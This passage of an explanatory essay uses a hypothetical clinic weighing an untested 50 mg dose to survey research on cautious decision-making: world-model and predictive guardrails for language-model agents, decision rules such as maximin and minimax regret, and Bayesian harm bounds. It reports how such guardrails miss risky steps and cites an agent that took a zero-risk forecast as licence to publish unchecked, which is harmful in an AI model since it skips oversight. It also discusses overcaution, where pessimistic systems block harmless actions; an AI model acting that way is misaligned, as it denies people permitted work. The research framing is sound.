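6. In the game itself, the agent simulates 128 random sequences of 100 actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first 50 actions and plans again.

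The fifth step exposes mistakes in the reward model before the agent can act on them. In the original version, the computer chooses the hypothetical sequence $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a person's judgement of the sequence would be and $p$ is the sequence's probability under the simulator. If $\lambda$ is zero, the videos may make no sense to the person judging them. If it is large, they stay close to ordinary behaviour. When the recordings contain only safe behaviour, a large $\lambda$ therefore also keeps the search away from danger.

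Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with a standard agent that learned by trial and error. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times first. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts.

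The comparison slightly favors ReQueST, because the researchers chose some of the reward model's settings by running agents in the game itself. They did this because the simulated video was too unreliable for testing the finished agent, with apples that flickered in and out of view. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world application.

In the experiment most relevant to the clinic, the researchers removed every clip that contained a fall and retrained everything. The new agent was about as safe as the original, even though its simulator had been trained without any falls. This was possible because the people rating the videos already knew that falling was bad and gave low ratings to positions near the edge, so the simulator only had to show the edge getting closer.

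Some dangers give no such warning. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go. They suggest practising with plastic cups. In the clinic, ReQueST can teach a learner which outcomes are bad, but not how often an untried dose causes them. A pharmacologist watching simulated patients on 50 mg could recognise serious harm, but the simulator would determine how many were harmed.

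### Simulating an irreversible purchase

Agents based on language models now use world models to check actions they can't undo. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy an item that fits a description. Checkout ends the task, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. Before checking out, the agent used a world model to predict the result. It bought the item only if the model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. The table gives the success rates of four of the seven agents, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

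| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

The checks helped every agent, but the best success rate was only 65%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to four checks. More checks sometimes made the results worse. Li and colleagues say this is because repeated checking leads the agent into situations where the model's predictions are less reliable.

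Their world models gave an exact prediction of the shop's next response 77% to 79% of the time. If errors were independent, 79% accuracy per step would leave only about 9% of ten-step simulations without a mistake. Many mistakes are harmless, though. When the researchers replayed simulated action sequences in the actual shop, the sequences succeeded about 67% to 76% as often as agents working there directly. For GPT-4o, this relative success rate rose from 56% to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real search results.

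These world models had an advantage that the clinic lacks, because their training data of 70,000 recorded shopping sessions included failed ones and what follows a bad purchase. The variety of recorded behaviour mattered too. In a simulated science laboratory, a world model trained only on recordings of GPT-4o was much less reliable for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini. Adding recordings of other agents raised the corresponding figure from 49% to 81%. The overlap condition therefore also applies to a simulator's training data.

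### What the predictions missed

Some actions do their damage later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. SafePred uses a language model to predict both the immediate and later consequences of each action, and has the agent reconsider if the predicted consequences would break a safety rule.

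On the OS-Harm benchmark, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the rules from 87% to 99%. In a separate test on recorded actions, it labelled 90.6% correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. It must therefore have missed more than 9.4% of the unsafe actions, and more than half of them if one action in ten was unsafe. Weaker models used for the same simulation often mislabelled reasonable exploration as dangerous.

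Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined such systems with newer models. When a guard blocked actions predicted to have bad consequences, safety scores on office-style computer tasks rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100 for all four agents. On simulated household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for one agent and fell for the other three.

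In tests on recorded actions, several models had high overall accuracy but missed many risky steps, especially when predicting more than one step ahead. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most steps are harmless. If five steps in a hundred are dangerous, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

Some of the improvement in safety had little to do with accurate prediction. For one agent, Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, so that the guard blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be dangerous. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. When the researchers replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment, the safety score was 84.7, so checking single actions more accurately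 didn't prevent the remaining violations. Predictions can also make an agent less careful. In one recorded case, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) trained a small world model on action sequences with the hazards marked. In recorded tests, the model intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the long unsafe sequences. With agents running live, the safety rate was 72.9%.

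A language model can also replace the whole environment, which is cheaper than building one. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the exact state of a software system and the code for an action, and asked them to predict the result. With extended reasoning switched off, the models almost always predicted the new state correctly when an action changed nothing, but did far worse when it changed something, as actions that can do lasting damage usually do. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the new state correctly in 22% of cases with one or two changes and 4% of cases with seven or more. In the cases with one or two changes, it predicted the system's reply correctly 80% of the time, so an agent would often have seen a correct message while the simulated state behind it was wrong.

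According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), safety tests in which a language model emulates the agent's tools have a false positive rate of 31.2%. The survey also finds that more realistic test environments consistently reveal more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that cover similar risks, so emulated tests can also make an agent look safer than it is.

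### Simulating 50 mg

The clinic could build a simulator from its own records. Each of the following three simulators exactly reproduces the harm rates at 10, 20 and 30 mg.

| Assumption in the simulator | Patients harmed per million simulated at 50 mg |
|---|---|
| Harm doubles every 10 mg | about 160,000 |
| Harm follows a quadratic curve | about 110,000 |
| Harm levels off at 30 mg | about 40,000 |

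With a million simulated patients, the first simulator's 95% confidence interval runs only from 15.9% to 16.1%. But the 16% was already in the formula, and the simulation just adds random noise and averages it away. A neural network fitted to the same records has no more information about 50 mg than these formulas do. Its design and training determine how it extends the curve beyond 30 mg, and its users may find that assumption harder to see.

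*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that searching for the best action in a simulator can favour actions whose results the simulator predicts too optimistically. Suppose the clinic simulates ten new treatment plans that would each really harm 6% of patients, and the simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the plan that looks safest will appear to harm only about 2.9% of patients, well below the clinic's limit of 5%.

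### Modelling how the body clears the drug

A simulator can provide real information about 50 mg if it includes knowledge that isn't in the harm records. Suppose patients take the drug every day, and enzymes in the liver remove it. The enzymes can work only so fast. If $C$ is the concentration in the blood, a standard model of such enzymes has them remove

$$\frac{V\,C}{K+C}$$

milligrams per day, where $V$ is the most they can remove and $K$ is the concentration at which they work at half that rate. The concentration settles when the body removes as much as the patient takes. Setting the formula equal to the daily dose $d$ gives

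$$C=\frac{K\,d}{V-d}.$$

The clinic can measure $C$ at the doses it already gives. Suppose doses of 10, 20 and 30 mg typically produce concentrations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 mg per litre. The first two results give $K$ = 1 mg per litre and $V$ = 60 mg per day, and the formula then correctly predicts the third. At 50 mg it predicts 5 mg per litre, five times the concentration at 30 mg. The clinic has never seen a patient with that much of the drug in their blood, so it still can't calculate the rate of harm, but it has a good reason not to expect harm to level off.

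Suppose instead that the concentrations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 mg per litre. The enzymes are then far from their limit, so 50 mg should produce about 1.0 mg per litre. If one patient in five clears the drug slowly and already reaches that concentration on 30 mg, the clinic can check how often those patients come to harm. Suppose 4.4% of them do, compared with 3.9% of everyone else, which averages to the 4% in the records. The simulator then predicts that 50 mg would harm about 4.4% of ordinary patients, which is within the clinic's limit. The slow clearers would reach about 1.7 mg per litre on 50 mg, which is again outside the data, so the clinic should keep them on a lower dose.

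The harm records alone couldn't have distinguished these two cases. The new information comes from the blood tests and from the biology that justifies the formula. The clinic needs separate evidence for that biology, from laboratory studies of the enzymes or experience with similar drugs. It also has to assume that harm depends only on concentration, that slow clearers are otherwise as healthy as other patients, and that 50 mg doesn't slow the enzymes by damaging the liver.

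Other simulators depend on assumptions about how institutions work, for example, that nurses will notice a bad reaction within an hour or that a bank can reverse a mistaken payment until midnight. A duty roster or the bank's rules can support these assumptions, but records of ordinary days may not show what staff do in an emergency.

### Checking the simulator

The most direct check is to predict cases with known outcomes. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) did this for a video model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight robot policies on five tasks. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. An accurate ranking is enough to choose between policies, but a correct ranking of doses wouldn't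 tell the clinic whether a rate is above or below 5%.

The same team used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes containing hazards, then reproduced examples on real robots. The robot tests confirmed dangers found in simulation, but couldn't reveal any that hadn't shown up there.

The clinic's masking test is a check of this kind, but it only covers doses up to 30 mg. For a better check, the clinic could fit the same sort of clearance model to the low-dose records of 50 older drugs and compare its predictions with what happened when doctors later gave higher doses. If 46 of the predictions were close, the method would deserve some trust, although the new drug might still resemble the four it predicted poorly.

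Another check is to compare different models' predictions. The three simulators in the table give widely different predictions for 50 mg, which is a useful warning. Similar predictions are weaker evidence, because models can share a mistake. For example, a logistic curve, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, fits the clinic's records almost perfectly and predicts about 15% harm at 50 mg. This is close to the doubling model's 16%, but only because both curves assume that harm keeps rising in much the same way.

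Accident records can test a simulator in cases that ordinary records don't cover. For example, someone may have taken 50 mg by mistake. But people who feel fine afterwards may never report it, so the rate of harm is hard to estimate. Suppose a poison centre knows of 20 people who came to serious harm after taking 50 mg. If 500 people made the mistake, the rate of harm is 4%, and if only 125 did, it is 16%. The reports are more useful for learning what kind of harm occurs. If most of the 20 had heart trouble and the clinic's simulator models only the liver, the simulator omits the main danger, and its estimate of the harm from 50 mg is probably too low.

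## Deciding while the danger remains uncertain

Even after all these steps, the clinic may know only that 50 mg would seriously harm between 4% and 8% of patients, and it still has to choose a dose. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that people can keep the whole range and choose a reasonable rule for acting on it. The clinic could also pick the simplest curve that fits the records and act as though it were true. Scientists often defend this kind of choice with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are preferable, but Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

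### Three rules

So far the clinic has used a fixed limit of 5%, which ignores how much good a dose does. Suppose it now measures benefits and harms on one scale, where preventing one case of serious harm is worth 1. The benefit of 50 mg is greater than that of 30 mg by an average of 0.03 per patient. The extra harm is between 0 and 0.04, because 30 mg already harms 4% of patients. The net value of moving a patient from 30 mg to 50 mg is therefore between −0.01 and 0.03.

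Under the maximin rule, the clinic chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst case for 50 mg is a loss of 0.01, while staying at 30 mg changes nothing, so the clinic keeps everyone on 30 mg.

Under minimax regret, it compares each option with what someone who knew the true rate would do, and makes the largest possible shortfall as small as it can. Suppose it gives 50 mg to a share $s$ of patients. If the dose is as good as it could be, the other patients miss a benefit of 0.03 each. If it is as bad as it could be, the patients who get it lose 0.01 each. The largest possible regret per patient is

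$$\max\{0.03\,(1-s),\;0.01\,s\},$$

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. This gives $s=75\%$ and a worst regret of 0.0075, compared with 0.03 if everyone stays on 30 mg and 0.01 if everyone gets 50 mg. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of worst-case regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment.

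A Bayesian clinic assigns a probability to each possible rate and chooses the dose with the highest expected value. If it considers every rate from 4% to 8% equally likely, the expected extra harm is 0.02, so 50 mg gains 0.01 per patient and everyone should get it. If it instead assigns 80% probability to a rate of 8% and 20% to a rate of 4%, the expected extra harm is 0.032, and everyone should stay on 30 mg. The clinic can't tell from the records which prior is better, and a bad prior can keep a learner from ever finding out, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does.

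### When the harm is a catastrophe

Under minimax regret, the clinic would run the trial it has been trying to avoid. Out of 10,000 patients, 7,500 would get 50 mg, and up to 300 more of them would be seriously harmed than if they had taken 30 mg. The rule allows this because it treats a missed benefit and an injury as interchangeable.

The clinic could give harm ten times as much weight. The net value of 50 mg then lies between −0.37 and 0.03, and the rules give these answers:

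| Rule | Share on 50 mg | Share on 50 mg, harm weighted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax regret | 75% | 7.5% |
| Bayesian, all rates from 4% to 8% equally likely | 100% | 0% |

Even with the heavier weight, minimax regret puts 750 patients in 10,000 on 50 mg. Any weight $w$ above 0.75 gives a share of $0.75/w$, which is never zero. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) studies a rule that squares the regret, which makes large losses count for more, and finds that the best minimax rule then always splits the patients between treatments, however narrow the range.

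A clinic that considers such a trial unacceptable therefore has to rule it out separately, for example by keeping its 5% limit. If the limit applies to the average over all patients, up to 25% may get 50 mg, since 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% = 5%. If it applies only to the patients who get 50 mg, no patient may get that dose, because 8% exceeds the limit.

Critics of worst-case rules say the worst case is often implausible. Opocher agrees this can be a weakness and suggests recalculating the worst case once data arrive. The objection is weak here because 50 mg would harm 8% of patients if harm just kept rising as fast as it did between 20 and 30 mg.

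### Changing an old policy without making things worse

Maximin is most useful when an existing policy has known results. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, use it to improve fixed rules that leave no overlap in the data. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of all models that fit the records and satisfy some assumption, such as a smoothness bound. If $V(\pi,m)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $m$, their method chooses

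$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{m\in\mathcal M}V(\pi,m).$$

The old policy has the same value under every model in $\mathcal M$, because the records show how it performed. If the old policy is among the candidates, the method replaces it only with a policy whose worst-case value is at least as high. The new policy is therefore no worse than the old one if the true model is in $\mathcal M$. With finite data, this guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and up to a sampling error, which grows with the complexity of the candidate policies.

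At the clinic, this method keeps everyone on 30 mg. If the extra benefit of 50 mg were worth 0.05, the net value of switching would be between 0.01 and 0.05, and the method would move everyone to 50 mg. But if harm keeps doubling and the true rate is 16%, switching would reduce net value by 0.07 per patient. The guarantee would not apply, because a rate of 16% violates the smoothness bound used to calculate the range of 4% to 8%.

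Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a risk score that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding how to release people before trial. The score adds points for factors such as a violent current offence, a pending charge and earlier convictions. Anyone with four or more points is flagged as having a higher risk of violent crime. The researchers had data on 1,891 cases from a randomised trial, and the judge saw the scores in 948 of them. The data showed the effect of providing the scores, but not what would have happened if someone with five points had not been flagged.

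To extrapolate, the researchers limited how much the effect could change with each point of the score. They set the limit at three times the largest change between neighbouring scores. The limit was 4.7 percentage points for unflagged people but 130 for flagged people, which hardly restricts anything. The researchers could therefore learn something about removing flags but almost nothing about adding them.

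The result depended on how much weight the researchers gave a violent crime relative to a flag, which can make detention more likely. When a violent crime counted between 1 and 11 times as much as a flag, the method raised the threshold from four points to six, which removed 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it kept the old threshold. The researchers also let the method change the points themselves, and it returned to the original system once a violent crime counted at least five times as much as a flag. When they weighed violent crimes against the judge's bail decisions instead of the flags, they found no change that was safe at any meaningful level of confidence. The same was true of the system's overall bail recommendations.

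Even when the method finds an improvement, the safe policy can fall short of the best one. In one of the paper's invented examples, the safe policy raises welfare by 2.5%, while the best policy would raise it by 4.2%. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this gap can't exceed a limit that depends on how much the models in $\mathcal M$ disagree.

### Protecting groups as well as the average

A policy can improve the average while making some groups worse off. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) compares two policies that both have an average gain of 1. The first produces a gain of 4 for half the population and a loss of 2 for the other half, while the second produces a gain of 1 for everyone. The paper's method maximizes expected value, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on the expected share of the population in groups made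 worse off.

Suppose two groups are the same size. The estimated effect of a treatment is 10 in the first, with a standard deviation of 10, and 1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.32. An ordinary Bayesian would treat both. There is a 16% chance that the treatment harms the first group, so treating it adds 8 percentage points to the expected share of people harmed. Treating the second group adds less than 0.1 points. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, the method treats only the second group, although the first has the larger expected benefit.

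Jia and colleagues applied this method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in the Vietnam War to rate each region's security from 1 to 5. Fixed tables combined 20 scores into one rating, which commanders used when choosing targets for air strikes. They targeted 1,024 of 1,954 regions in the last quarter of 1969. Earlier research had found that the strikes were largely counterproductive and increased insurgent activity.

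The researchers asked whether data available at the time could have produced better tables. They judged the results by regional safety, the economy and civic society in January 1970. Because the tables were fixed, there was no overlap, and the method had to extrapolate using a prior about how smoothly a rating's effects vary between regions. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the new tables rated most regions as more secure and gave less weight to military factors and more to economic and social ones.

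Nobody can go back and test the new tables, so the estimated improvement depends on the prior. In simulations without overlap, a smoother prior led the method to extrapolate further and make more groups worse off. The limit also does not account for the size of each loss, so a group that does slightly worse counts as much as an equally large group that suffers a catastrophe.

### Caution in learning agents

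In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log and can't try anything itself. A pessimistic agent calculates a lower confidence bound on the value of each policy and chooses the policy with the highest bound. Suppose a log contains 10,000 patients on 30 mg, of whom 4% came to serious harm, and ten patients on 50 mg, none of whom did. If the only goal is to avoid serious harm, an agent that compares average harm rates would choose 50 mg. But with 95% confidence, the data show only that the harm rate is below 4.3% at 30 mg and below 26% at 50 mg, so a pessimistic agent chooses 30 mg. It would need about 70 unharmed patients on 50 mg to change its choice. If the log had no patients on 50 mg, it would assume that dose harms every patient.

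An agent may also face situations unlike any in its training. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) trains many neural networks to predict rewards from the same experience. The networks agree about familiar situations but tend to disagree about new ones. The method repeatedly draws $N$ networks at random, averages the $k$ that predict the lowest rewards for the current policy, and improves the policy against that average. With $k=1$ and $N=20$, the agent prepares for something close to the worst case.

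In one test, agents received a reward of 1 for correctly naming a handwritten digit. They could instead choose an action that always gave 0.25, which the researchers compare to asking for help. The researchers then showed the agents pictures of clothing. An agent trained in the usual way chose the sure reward less than 2% of the time. The 1-of-20 agent chose it 29% of the time when a single policy had to cover all the pictures, and 89% of the time when it worked out a policy for each picture separately. All the agents still named at least 96.9% of digits correctly.

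Nobody had told the agents which action was safe, so they needed enough digits to learn that one action always gave a reward. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digits, the robust agents were no more cautious than the others.

In a driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but afterwards they appeared on the road as well. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, while the robust ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. This worked because some of the networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one beside it. If every network had predicted no harm, the agent would have had no reason to slow down.

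In *Learning When Not to Learn*, an agent can either commit to an existing policy in each case, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstain and earn 0. If it abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have done. It knows that committing is worthwhile in one familiar kind of case, and that the expected reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that kind of case.

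The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar case, with a radius of $\ln T$ for $T$ cases, and divides it into small cells. Outside the region, the agent always abstains. Inside, it commits until the results in a cell show with high confidence that committing does more harm than good. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its expected regret per case is at most

$$\frac{L+\sigma^2}{T^{1/(n+2)}}+q_T,$$

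where $n$ is the number of measurements per case, $\sigma^2$ reflects the noise in the rewards, and $q_T$ is the probability that a case falls outside the region. The last term is the price of caution, because the agent gives up every possible benefit outside the region. For any fixed distribution of cases, regret per case still goes to zero, since fewer cases fall outside as the region grows. The growth is slow, though. The radius is about 14 for a million cases and 28 for a trillion.

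The trusted region isn't safe in the clinic's sense, because a single mistake near its edge can cause a loss of about 14 times $L$. The theory allows this because the loss is small when spread over a million cases. The paper acknowledges that its errors, unlike a trap, are irreparable only for a fixed number of cases. The clinic also doesn't already know of any kind of patient for whom 50 mg is worthwhile, so it wouldn't know where to centre the region.

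### Bounding the probability of harm

A system can also check each proposed action against many hypotheses and block the action if a credible one predicts too much harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for such a check. The system starts with a prior over a list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to the observations and to harm. After observing data $D$, it updates the probability of each theory $\tau$ by Bayes' rule. The check is meant to limit the probability of harm, $H=1$, under the unknown true theory $\tau^*$, given $x$, which denotes an action and the situation in which it is taken.

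Their first result uses the theory that best combines plausibility with danger:

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\,P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D).$$

With enough data, the true probability of harm is at most the probability under $\tilde\tau$. This result assumes that the prior gives the true theory a positive probability, that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. The clinic can't use the result because its theories violate the last assumption: "harm keeps doubling" and "harm levels off" predict the same records at 10, 20 and 30 mg. Even when the assumptions hold, the result doesn't determine how much data is enough.

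The second result drops the requirements that observations be independent and that theories predict different data. The system ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the resulting set $I^\alpha$. If $\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

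$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\le\max_{\tau\in I^\alpha}P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

at all times and for every action. To choose $\alpha$, someone has to judge how small the prior probability of the true theory might be.

Suppose the clinic starts with three equally likely theories, under which 50 mg harms 4%, 11% or 16% of patients. All three fit its records equally well, so each keeps a probability of one third. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. All three stay in the set, so the bound is 16% and the system blocks the dose. If the true rate is 4%, the bound will still be 16% after another million patients on lower doses.

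Giving the 16% theory a prior probability of only 1% doesn't help. If that theory is true, the guarantee holds only if $\alpha$ is below 0.0005, which is well below the theory's probability of 0.01. In general, if the guarantee covers a theory and the records never count against it, the theory stays in the set.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Rewards were random, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With $\alpha$ near 0, the system rejected almost every action, so it caused few explosions but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as a system that averaged the theories' probabilities of harm.

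The threshold also mattered. Even a system that knew the true theory often caused an explosion when it allowed a 10% risk at each step. If every action carried that risk, 93% of runs would end in an explosion.

### The cost of caution, and some replies

Pessimism prevents disasters by treating a lack of evidence as a reason not to act, but it also keeps false alarms from being corrected. If 50 mg harms 4% of patients, the maximin rule leaves the clinic's patients worse off by 0.03 each, which is as bad as 300 cases of serious harm for every 10,000 patients. If the dose harms 8%, the same rule prevents a loss equivalent to only 100 cases.

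Medicine has a similar bias. Manski describes the common practice of keeping an old treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. A small trial can easily fail to detect a real improvement.

One reply is that a false alarm does limited harm and people can correct it later, whereas a catastrophe is irreversible. This argument is strong for a robot that moves too slowly near a cliff, but weaker in medicine, where a patient who goes without a useful dose may also die.

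Bengio and colleagues treat overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a harmless action is harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. *Learning When Not to Learn* suggests that good results in one cell could justify extending the trusted region around it. That would help with actions near the familiar ones, but it needs a smoothness bound that the clinic can trust.

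Where possible, it is better to look for safe information before applying any of these rules. With an extra benefit of 0.03, the clinic only needs to know whether the rate at 50 mg is above or below 7%. If a blood test at 30 mg narrowed the range to between 4% and 6%, everyone would get 50 mg under all three rules. If harm counts ten times as much, the threshold falls to 4.3%, and the test would have to be far more precise.

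The value of such a test depends on which rule the clinic uses. Suppose the test would reveal the true rate, and the clinic considers every rate from 4% to 8% equally likely. Without the test, a Bayesian clinic gives everyone 50 mg and gains 0.01 per patient on average. With it, the clinic would give 50 mg only if the rate is below 7%, which raises the expected gain to 0.01125. For 10,000 patients, the test is worth as much as preventing about 12 cases of serious harm.

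Under maximin, the test has no value before its result is known. In the worst case, it shows that 50 mg is too dangerous, and the clinic keeps everyone on 30 mg, as it would have done without the test. A clinic that also uses maximin to decide whether to test will therefore refuse to pay anything for it. Anyone who wants a cautious learner to correct its false alarms has to make it look for evidence it can gather safely, because its caution gives it no reason to do so.
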